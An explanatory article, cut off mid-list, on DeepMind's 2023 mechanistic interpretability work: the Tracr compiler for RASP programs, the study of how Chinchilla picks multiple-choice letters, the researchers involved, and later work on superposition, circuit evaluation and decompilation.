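# DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work in 2023: Tracr, the Chinchilla circuit study and Neel Nanda's team

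## The team, its people and the models it studied

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained neural network has learned. In 2023 a small team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, applied it to language models, which predict how a text continues and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The team wanted to know whether a person can read a model's algorithm from its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. One of the two main results that year was *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a working model. The other, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), traced how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

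Neel Nanda joined the team in early 2023 and later took it over. On the podcast AXRP, he compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. A trained model never had source code, though. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve predictions, and the resulting procedure is stored in them without labels. Nanda saw the core of the field as working out what one saved copy of a model does and why, however slow and laborious the work. He considered how training had produced that copy a secondary question.

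In The Inside View's September 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said the approach could work because a model learns an algorithm, and the algorithms that fit its architecture most naturally make sense to people. Nanda called this a bold hypothesis and warned that researchers in the field trick themselves very easily.

### One sentence through a transformer

Both DeepMind studies concern transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Take this text as the input:

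*Ada Lovelace admired Babbage. Babbage admired Ada*

A good guess at the next word is "Lovelace", though a full stop would also do.

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla, for example, splits "Sociology" into "Soci" and "ology". For simplicity, this example treats each word and the full stop as one token, which makes eight. The model works on all eight positions in parallel and predicts the next token at each. The prediction that matters here is the one it makes at position eight, where the second "Ada" appears.

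At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as a learned code for the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector is called the *residual stream*, and Lindner and colleagues describe it as a type of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. At the start, the vector at position eight encodes little beyond "Ada", but by the last layer it has to contain enough information for the model to favour "Lovelace".

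Information gets from one position to another only through *attention heads*. From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. Roughly, the query encodes what a position needs, the key what a position has on offer, and the value what the head will copy if the two match. The head takes the dot product of the query at position eight with the key at every position up to eight, since a model of this type cannot look ahead. A function called softmax turns those products into proportions that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream at position eight. With $x$ for the vectors at all positions, stacked as rows:

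$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_V W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, and $W_O$ converts the mixed values back to the size of the residual stream. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions a head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. Researchers can therefore analyse the two pairs separately, as the head's QK and OV circuits.

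To copy "Lovelace" to position eight, a head must attend to position two, the token right after the earlier "Ada". A single head cannot identify that position, because the key there is computed from a vector that at first encodes "Lovelace" and nothing about its neighbour. It takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into position two the information that the previous token was "Ada". The later head's query at position eight matches that information, so the head attends to position two and copies "Lovelace" across. Researchers call the later head an *induction head*.

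The other component of a layer is the *MLP*, or multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. It computes $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $\sigma(xW_1)$ are the neurons. In the example, an MLP at position two could combine "Lovelace" with the "Ada" that a head has just brought in, and add that this is a nineteenth-century mathematician, which neither name implies alone.

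After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at position eight by a final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. That gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, the logits very nearly split into a sum as well. The one complication is that the model first divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, $RMS$. If that number stays fixed, a head or MLP with output $f$ contributes

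$$\Delta = \frac{1}{RMS}\,W_U f$$

directly to the logits. One run of the model therefore shows how much each component pushed "Lovelace" up or down.

This direct contribution leaves out the effect of the earlier of the two heads, which adds only to position two and not directly to the prediction at position eight. Researchers can measure that effect with *activation patching*. They run the model on a second text that begins "Mary Lovelace", save the earlier head's output at position two, and substitute it into the run on the original text. The stored information is now "the token before this one was Mary", so the induction head finds no match and the logit of "Lovelace" falls. The size of the drop measures the earlier head's effect. The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce one behaviour.

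A *feature* is a property that the model represents internally, such as "the previous token was Ada" or "this is a surname". Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A vector of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but text has many more properties worth tracking. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than the vector has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when two features rarely occur together. For example, a token is rarely both a mathematician's surname and a closing bracket in a computer program. But superposition makes activations harder to interpret, because no single number in the vector stands for a single property. Lindner and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had studied superposition only in networks of one or two layers running very simple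 algorithms.

Researchers now dispute how much real networks rely on superposition. It was the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as the famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1 and that architectural problems and weak tools were mostly to blame. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and an image model is weak evidence about language models, but there is also evidence from language models themselves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain MLP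 neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, with few active at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Thomas McGrath, who had also worked on Tracr, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. These findings suggest that the field gave up on individual neurons too early, though they don't prove that directions never overlap.

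### Small models and a large one

Before 2023, nearly all the circuits that researchers understood came from small models. The founding work on transformer circuits used models with two layers and no MLPs. The best-known circuit in a real language model, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence, came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Chinchilla is about 600 times larger. It has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs add to the residual stream at every position.

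Nobody knew whether findings from small models would carry over to larger ones. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Nanda about this in February 2023, Nanda said he was confused about it too and that there was little data. The main evidence was the induction head, which Nanda and colleagues had found in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to 13 billion weights. Nanda later found induction heads in Chinchilla as well, he told The Inside View. This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns only one mechanism, which is unusually simple and general.

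Lieberum and colleagues named a second weakness in the earlier work. Researchers had usually identified which components mattered and how information flowed between them, but had focused less on *what* the information was. Without knowing that, nobody can predict how a circuit will behave on inputs unlike those in the study.

The DeepMind team approached these problems with two very different kinds of model. Tracr turns programs into very small transformers. A person writes each program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, so researchers know the model's algorithm in advance and can check an interpretability method's results against it. Chinchilla had no known algorithm to check against, but it was a large, capable model of the kind researchers ultimately wanted to understand.

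DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights, so outsiders could not examine its internals. Even inside the company, the study needed special engineering. Matthew Rahtz and Vladimir Mikulik designed the first codebase for small models, and János Kramár extensively redesigned it for large ones. Sebastian Borgeaud and Diego de Las Casas, who were not on the project, helped fit it to DeepMind's language models. Nanda did not think access to such models was the main attraction of doing interpretability research at an industry laboratory. In The Inside View, he said that proprietary models and computing power mattered much less for interpretability than for research on supervising very capable systems, and that he liked working on open-source models because he could share the results.

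### Who did what

In March 2023 Mikulik led mechanistic interpretability at DeepMind. This work was part of the Alignment team, led by Rohin Shah, which ran many small projects at once, all meant to keep advanced AI from acting against its designers' wishes. Geoffrey Irving led a sister team, Scalable Alignment. On 20 April, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research were merging into a single unit under that new name.

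Tracr predates Nanda's arrival, and he is not among its authors. Mikulik had the initial idea and David Lindner led the project.

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in about 2020, nearly went into finance, and instead spent a year on internships at three places that worked on AI safety, one of them DeepMind. He then joined Anthropic under Chris Olah, whom Nanda credits with founding the field, and helped write the paper that set out the view of transformers described above. After leaving, he worked independently on a one-layer model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. He found that the model represents numbers as rotations around a circle, so adding two angles gives the sum, and going past a full turn gives the wrap-around. Tom Lieberum, who later led the Chinchilla study, co-authored the paper on this work, so the two had worked together before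 Nanda joined the team. The February episode of AXRP introduced Nanda as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

The Chinchilla paper followed in July 2023. Lieberum led it, working from a proposal by Mikulik, and did most of the experiments. Nanda, the fourth of seven authors, gave feedback on the draft and high-level advice. It is easy to overestimate his role in hindsight, because he became the team's public face and its two best-known papers from 2023 tend to be associated with him. The contribution statements in the two papers give the following division of labour.

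| Person | Tracr | Chinchilla study |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mikulik | Proposed the idea, wrote the RASP implementation, co-developed the compiler, advised, co-wrote | Proposed the project, co-designed the first codebase, gave feedback on the draft |
| David Lindner | Led the project, co-developed the compiler, ran the compression experiments, co-wrote | Not an author |
| Tom Lieberum | Not an author; thanked for discussions | Led the project, did most of the experiments, co-drafted |
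| János Kramár | Co-developed the compiler, derived the theoretical results | Redesigned the codebase for large models |
| Matthew Rahtz | Co-developed the compiler, wrote documentation, led the open-source release | Co-designed the first codebase, helped with analysis and project management, co-drafted |
| Thomas McGrath | Advised on research direction | Not an author; thanked for early input |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Co-wrote | Not an author |
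| Neel Nanda | Not an author | Feedback on the draft, high-level advice |
| Rohin Shah | Not an author | Feedback on the draft, high-level advice |
| Geoffrey Irving | Not an author; thanked for discussions | High-level advice and feedback |

Kramár, Mikulik and Rahtz are the only people on both author lists.

Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he joined expecting to be an individual researcher. He said the lead unexpectedly decided to step down "a few months after I joined", and he gradually took over without knowing whether he would be good at it. He didn't give the month or name the lead, but it was almost certainly Mikulik, who held the post in March 2023.

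Nanda still led the team in 2026, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, a research-training programme where he mentors. Kramár also stayed. In December 2025 he, Nanda and six others published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which they announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

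## Tracr: compiling programs into transformer weights

Researchers can't directly check an explanation of how a trained model performs a task, because nobody knows the model's true algorithm. They can intervene on the model and see whether the explanation predicts the result, but a wrong explanation may pass some of those tests. Lindner and colleagues compared this to inventing a microscope lens without ever looking through it at a familiar shape. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, so researchers can check an explanation of a compiled model against the program it runs.

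### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) in 2021 as a way of thinking about what transformers can compute. The basic variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token. A program starts with two of these sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, counted from zero).

*Elementwise* operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. On the input "hello", for example, `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

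To move information between positions, as an attention head does, a program uses *select* and *aggregate*. Select compares two sequences and produces a *selector*, the other type of variable in RASP. A selector is a matrix of ones and zeros, and it corresponds to an attention pattern. Take the input "abc", whose indices are [0, 1, 2], and compare them with the fixed sequence [1, 0, 2] under the condition "smaller than". Each row of the matrix belongs to one number in the fixed sequence, and has a 1 wherever an index is smaller than that number. Aggregate then averages the values that each row picks out. If the three positions hold the values 10, 20 and 30, the result is [10, 0, 15]:

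| Fixed number | Position 0 (value 10) | Position 1 (value 20) | Position 2 (value 30) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The first row picks out 10. The second is empty because no index is smaller than 0, and RASP outputs 0 for an empty row. The third averages 10 and 20.

A real attention head cannot produce an empty row, since softmax always gives proportions that add up to one. Tracr therefore puts a start token in front of every input, which receives the attention when a row selects nothing. A token that the selector selects gets a raw score of 1, any other token gets 0 and the start token gets ½. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax. The start token then receives practically no attention if the row selects at least one other token (50 against 100), and practically all of it if the row selects none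 (50 against 0). Tokens with equal scores share the attention equally, which gives the average that RASP requires.

### Compiling a program step by step

The paper's main example is `frac_prevs`. At each position it computes the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

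The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and everything before it, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with `tokens` and `indices` at one end and the output at the other. An arrow runs from `tokens` to `is_x`, and both `is_x` and `indices` feed into `frac_prevs`.
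2. It works out which values each sequence can contain. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are. With inputs of up to three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, ⅓, ½, ⅔ or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP. The selector `prevs` becomes the QK circuit of an attention head, written as a single matrix $W_{QK}$, and the averaging of `is_x` becomes its OV circuit, $W_{OV}$.
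4. It assigns these pieces to layers, so that `is_x` is ready before the head has to average it. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the order is always correct but the model is sometimes deeper than necessary.
5. It gives every sequence its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them from the first layer to the last. At this stage the model exists in Craft, an intermediate language in which each dimension has a label such as `tokens:a`.
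6. It converts the labelled model into ordinary weight matrices, splitting $W_{QK}$ into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and $W_{OV}$ into $W_V$ and $W_O$.

The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input: one for each possible token, one for each position, and one that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr stores a *categorical* variable, such as the token, using one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the actual value and 0 in the rest. It stores a *numerical* variable, such as `frac_prevs`, as a number in a single dimension.

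On the input x, a, c, x, the first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the architecture has to begin with one. The first MLP then fills in `is_x`, and the second attention layer fills in `frac_prevs`:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions the head averages over | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
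| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

The last MLP does nothing either, and the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

Tracr could handle every task in the original RASP paper, but the team had to rewrite some of the programs because a single attention head cannot combine selectors freely. Suppose a program should select tokens that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the two score matrices gives a token a score of 1 if it meets one condition and 2 if it meets both. Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100, so tokens that scored 2 get practically all the attention and those that scored 1 get practically none. This is correct for "A and B", but not for "A or B". János Kramár proved that no other choice of matrix works for "or", except for very special pairs of conditions. A programmer can get around this by first building a variable that holds pairs of values, but this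 requires many more dimensions.

### Squeezing the compiled models

Reserving separate dimensions for every variable is wasteful, and trained models probably don't do it. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to force superposition on their compiled models. They trained a single matrix $W$ that squeezes the $D$ dimensions of the residual stream into a smaller number $d$. Every layer writes to the stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose $W^T$. All the other weights stayed frozen. The training minimised

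$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(W,x)+\sum_{i}\big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures how far the compressed model's answer is from the original's, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the original and the compressed model. The second term is meant to keep the compressed model on the original program, since a model could also reach the right answers by another route.

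For `frac_prevs`, six dimensions performed the task essentially as well as the original fourteen; with fewer dimensions, performance fell. When $W$ compressed the fourteen dimensions to eight, the features that the program needs, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had dimensions to themselves. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c were gone, because the program never needs to tell those tokens apart. The position features overlapped, as the theory of superposition predicts for features that never occur together. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate needed from unneeded features in this way. The team also found that `tokens:x` and `is_x` shared part of their space, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. Earlier work on superposition had not covered this kind of overlap.

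The second program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list. For 30, 10, 20, the places are 2, 0 and 1. Attention heads compute averages, not sums, so Tracr has the head attend to the $w$ smaller numbers and the start token, and copy a 1 from the start token and 0 from the rest. The average is $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP recovers $w$ from it. A second head then moves each number to its place.

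The compressed version of `sort_unique` sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The team traced the difference to the variable for the target place. The compiled model stores it categorically, with one dimension per place, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a number in a single dimension. So the compressed model no longer followed the known program exactly, even though half of the training objective was meant to make it do so. This was a problem because compression was supposed to make the models more realistic while keeping their workings known.

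These experiments show the effect of compressing a finished program. They fixed the program in advance and let only $W$ change, whereas ordinary training shapes the computation and its storage together. Finding out whether trained models store features in superposition therefore requires studying trained models.

### The 2026 dispute over superposition

In October 2026 Cammarata challenged the standard evidence for superposition in trained models. The original example was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs acquired them in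 small steps. One began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

The technical companion by Tigges and colleagues is more guarded and accepts that some neurons have several meanings. It reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related Qwen model raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within that limit, though these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about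 14,000 to 286,000 per token. This is a serious obstacle to reading a whole model neuron by neuron, but it doesn't show whether any individual neuron has several meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

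Nearly all of this concerns MLP neurons, whereas Tracr compressed the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the two to differ because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the neurons can be as clean as Cammarata believes while the residual stream still looks something like the compressed `frac_prevs`.

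### Tests on compiled and trained models

Lindner and colleagues listed many ways compiled models differ from trained ones. RASP programs give definite answers, whereas language models raise and lower probabilities. Compiled models leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling step that trained transformers normally use. Their weights are mostly zeros and each feature has its own axis, so people can read the model by looking at individual numbers. An interpretability tool might succeed on compiled models only because they are this easy to read, so the team called a test on them "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

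ACDC, an early tool to meet that standard, searches for a circuit by removing connections that make little difference to the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two Tracr models, one that computes the proportion of "x" and one that reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits exactly, with 10 and 15 connections. It set the removed signals to zero, which disturbs a compiled model very little because most of its signals are already zero, but can severely disrupt a trained model.

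Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built more realistic test models. They trained new transformers to reproduce the internal computation of Tracr's compiled ones, because compressing a Tracr model leaves its all-zero parts at zero. They matched each component of the compiled model with a component of the new one, replaced the activations of both with activations from another input, and penalised the new model if the two outputs then differed. They also replaced the activations of components that had no counterpart in the program and penalised any effect on the output, which stops the new model from doing part of the computation in those components. For `frac_prevs`, the resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained model than Tracr's do.

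The benchmark has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Earlier tests had not settled whether ACDC was better than an older method that selects whole components, but ACDC clearly beat it on the benchmark's 16 main Tracr models and one more from the literature. However, each model does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

Two years later, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these models to show a problem with the usual way of scoring circuits, which is to replace every signal outside a proposed circuit and measure how close the output stays to the full model's. The researchers made pairs of equally large circuits for ten InterpBench tasks and checked whether the circuit with the better score also better reproduced the model's answers on new inputs. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the worse circuit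 got the better score in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. When the replacements were zeros, this happened in more than 70 per cent of pairs on two of the tasks. The comparison is somewhat biased against using zeros, because the check on new inputs also used signals from other inputs. Still, ACDC's perfect result on Tracr models with zeros now looks like weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

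Researchers still use Tracr when they need two models that behave identically but differ inside. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, November 2026) compiles two programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". The programs give the same output for every possible input of up to four tokens, but only one breaks the rule into separate parts. The compiler's labels show which two directions in the residual stream carry each intermediate result. Lžičař's method, which compares how predictions shift under small changes to the model, distinguished the right pair of directions from 500 random pairs at all four intermediate steps. At the programs' final outputs, every random pair did as well as the right one.

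In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) tried to put known algorithms into a real language model. They trained GPT-2-large so that part of its residual stream matched that of a compiled model, while its predictions on ordinary text stayed about the same. The three tasks were checking that brackets balance, counting the "x"s in a string and adding two numbers. Accuracy was between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Noise in the matched part of the stream did much more damage than noise elsewhere, so the model was using that part. On inputs three times as long as those in training, bracket checking still reached 98.5 per cent, but counting fell to 2.8 per cent. The model hadn't learned a general way to count, so the known program describes its counting only near the training data.

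### From weights back to programs

Decompiling, or recovering the program from the weights, would come close to automating mechanistic interpretability. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network on about 533,000 Tracr programs and their weights. On new weights, 73 per cent of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. But its training data contained only compiled models, and Thurnherr and Riesen noted that weights learned through training are dense and unstructured by comparison.

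In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers with ordinary training into RASP programs. They first rewrote the whole model in a dialect of RASP, which works if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation. The resulting program is exact but unreadable. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. They then removed everything that made little difference to the output, which left three lines for this model. They counted a decompilation as successful if the short program gave the same answer as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

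The method's success depends largely on whether the model generalises to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Models generalised on eight algorithmic tasks, and the method decompiled all eight. They also generalised on 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as balanced brackets), and the method succeeded with nine. It failed on all six tasks and languages where the models didn't generalise. Huang and colleagues take those six failures as a sign that such models contain a complicated mix of heuristics rather than a short program. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five languages where the models did generalise, so a failure alone doesn't prove that a model lacks a short program.

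Some of the recovered programs were familiar, such as the two-step induction mechanism in a model that copies strings without repeated tokens. The trained sorting model writes the list out one number at a time, and at each step attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than the current one. Tracr's `sort_unique` instead counts smaller numbers to find each number's place. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, but consider it plausible that one contains small programs for particular tasks.

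## How Chinchilla picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer

### Why the team chose multiple choice

Because nearly all earlier circuits came from small models, a real test of scale needed a task that such models couldn't do. The task also had to follow a clear procedure, because circuit analysis had worked best on tasks of that kind. Lieberum and colleagues chose MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to professional accounting. MMLU has a reputation as a test of knowledge, but a model that knows the answer must also find the letter that belongs to it. The smaller Chinchilla models failed at this step:

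| Weights | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to pick the correct letter. The team also wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which option corresponds to "concent", with that string printed beside one of the letters. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on these, while the smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D.

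The team suspected that small models lacked the skill because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, rather than because the task is hard for a neural network. Results from later models support this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, gave several models simple questions whose answers were in the prompt. Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion weights, got all of them right, while GPT-2 Small got 6 per cent right. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested copies of the 7-billion-weight model Olmo saved during training on similar questions. Its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Researchers can therefore now study this behaviour in smaller models that anyone can download, instead of a model with 70 billion weights.

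### Direct and total effect

Take this question, in roughly the format of the study:

```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Mars
(C) Mercury
(D) Earth
Answer: (
```

The prompt ends with an open bracket, so the next token is a bare letter, here C. The team studied how Chinchilla gets from the answer, Mercury, to the letter C, not how it identifies Mercury as the answer.

The *direct effect* of an attention head or MLP is what its output adds to the logit of C without passing through any other component. Splitting the logits into a sum over components gives this contribution for each of the four letters, $\Delta_A$ to $\Delta_D$. The team then subtracted the average of the four:

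$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \Delta_C - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_A+\Delta_B+\Delta_C+\Delta_D\right)$$

If a head adds 2 to the logit of C and 0.4 to each of the other three letters, the average is 0.8 and the net effect on C is 1.2. A head that adds 2 to all four letters has a net effect of zero. It may still help the model answer with a letter at all, but the team deliberately excluded that part of the task.

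The *total effect* also includes later components' responses, and measuring it requires activation patching. If the researchers patch a head's output from a question whose answer is A into the run on the Mercury question, the total effect is the resulting rise in the net logit of A. A head that works mainly by affecting other heads has a large total effect and almost no direct effect. When later layers cancel what a head has added, its direct effect is large but its total effect is small.

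### Forty-five components

Lieberum and colleagues computed the direct effect of each of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, averaged over 128 questions from six MMLU topics on which the model did especially well. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect. Patching all 45 at once from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question, so these components largely determine the letter.

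Patching the 45 components one at a time gave messier results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. When B was the correct answer, nearly all 45 had a negative total effect, so patching in a component that should have favoured B made B less likely. The team had no explanation, but suspected that other components were compensating for the patched one. It decided against using total effects to weed out false positives among the 45 because they varied so much.

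### When later layers compensate

In the same month, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that this kind of compensation does happen in a Chinchilla model. Rahtz, Kramár and Mikulik worked on both studies. For the Hydra study, the team used the 7-billion-parameter version and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with the same layer's output on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

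In one example, the researchers knocked out attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer's logit. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and after the knockout they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation. Some researchers had attributed such compensation to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

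Patching a single component can therefore make its normal effect look much smaller than it is. This evidence is indirect for the letter circuit, because the 7-billion-parameter model can't do the letter task and a whole layer is a much coarser unit than a head.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for a simpler explanation of the Hydra effect than backup components that activate after damage. For example, if a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction of 1. The logit therefore falls by 2 instead of 3. The neuron seems to compensate for the missing head, but it is still following the same rule.

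To test this, they gradually changed the signal of one or two key neurons from normal to neutral and then to its opposite, in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights that judge statements true or false. Most components changed in proportion to the signal, whereas a reserve component would do nothing at first and then switch on. Of the 81 components that the key neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by working against the key neurons. McGrath and colleagues had also found roughly linear compensation. If Chinchilla works the same way, some of its compensating components are probably among those with consistently negative direct effects, which the 80 per cent figure leaves out.

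Direct effects can mislead in an unpatched model too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean opposite directions. The reversal is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Chinchilla wasn't among the models, but its head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40 of 80. Later layers may undo part of that head's contribution, which could be one reason its total effect was so much smaller than its direct effect.

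### From the option's text to its letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by where they attend from the last token:

- *Correct letter heads* attend to the label of the correct option, here C, and raise that letter's logit. The strongest is L40 H62, or head 62 in layer 40.
- *Single letter heads* attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct.
- *Uniform heads* spread their attention roughly evenly over the four letters.
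- *Amplification heads* attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information that is already there.

The boundaries between these groups are blurred. Most of the 13 MLPs were also specialised, strongly favouring one or two letters when those were correct. So Chinchilla's good score comes partly from components that could not solve the task alone.

The correct letter heads attend to the options' labels, not their texts. Before the study, one might have expected Chinchilla to work like an induction head, copying each letter onto the text of its option, finding the right text and reading off the letter there. It is less obvious how the heads could find the right label, because "(C)" comes before "Mercury" and the model can't look ahead, so a label can carry information only about the options before it. A head could work from that alone by ignoring every label that follows a correct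 option and choosing the last one left. The team thought that one head, L30 H45, might do something similar, but the correct letter heads mostly rely on other information.

The team found that source by patching only the connections into these heads' queries. The most important input came from L24 H18, which had stood out earlier for its large total effect and small direct effect. It attends from the last token to the end of the correct option's text. The team called this head and two similar ones *content gatherers*. In the example, the route runs as follows:

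1. At each label, MLPs strengthen the information about which letter it is. They do this for all four letters, whichever is correct.
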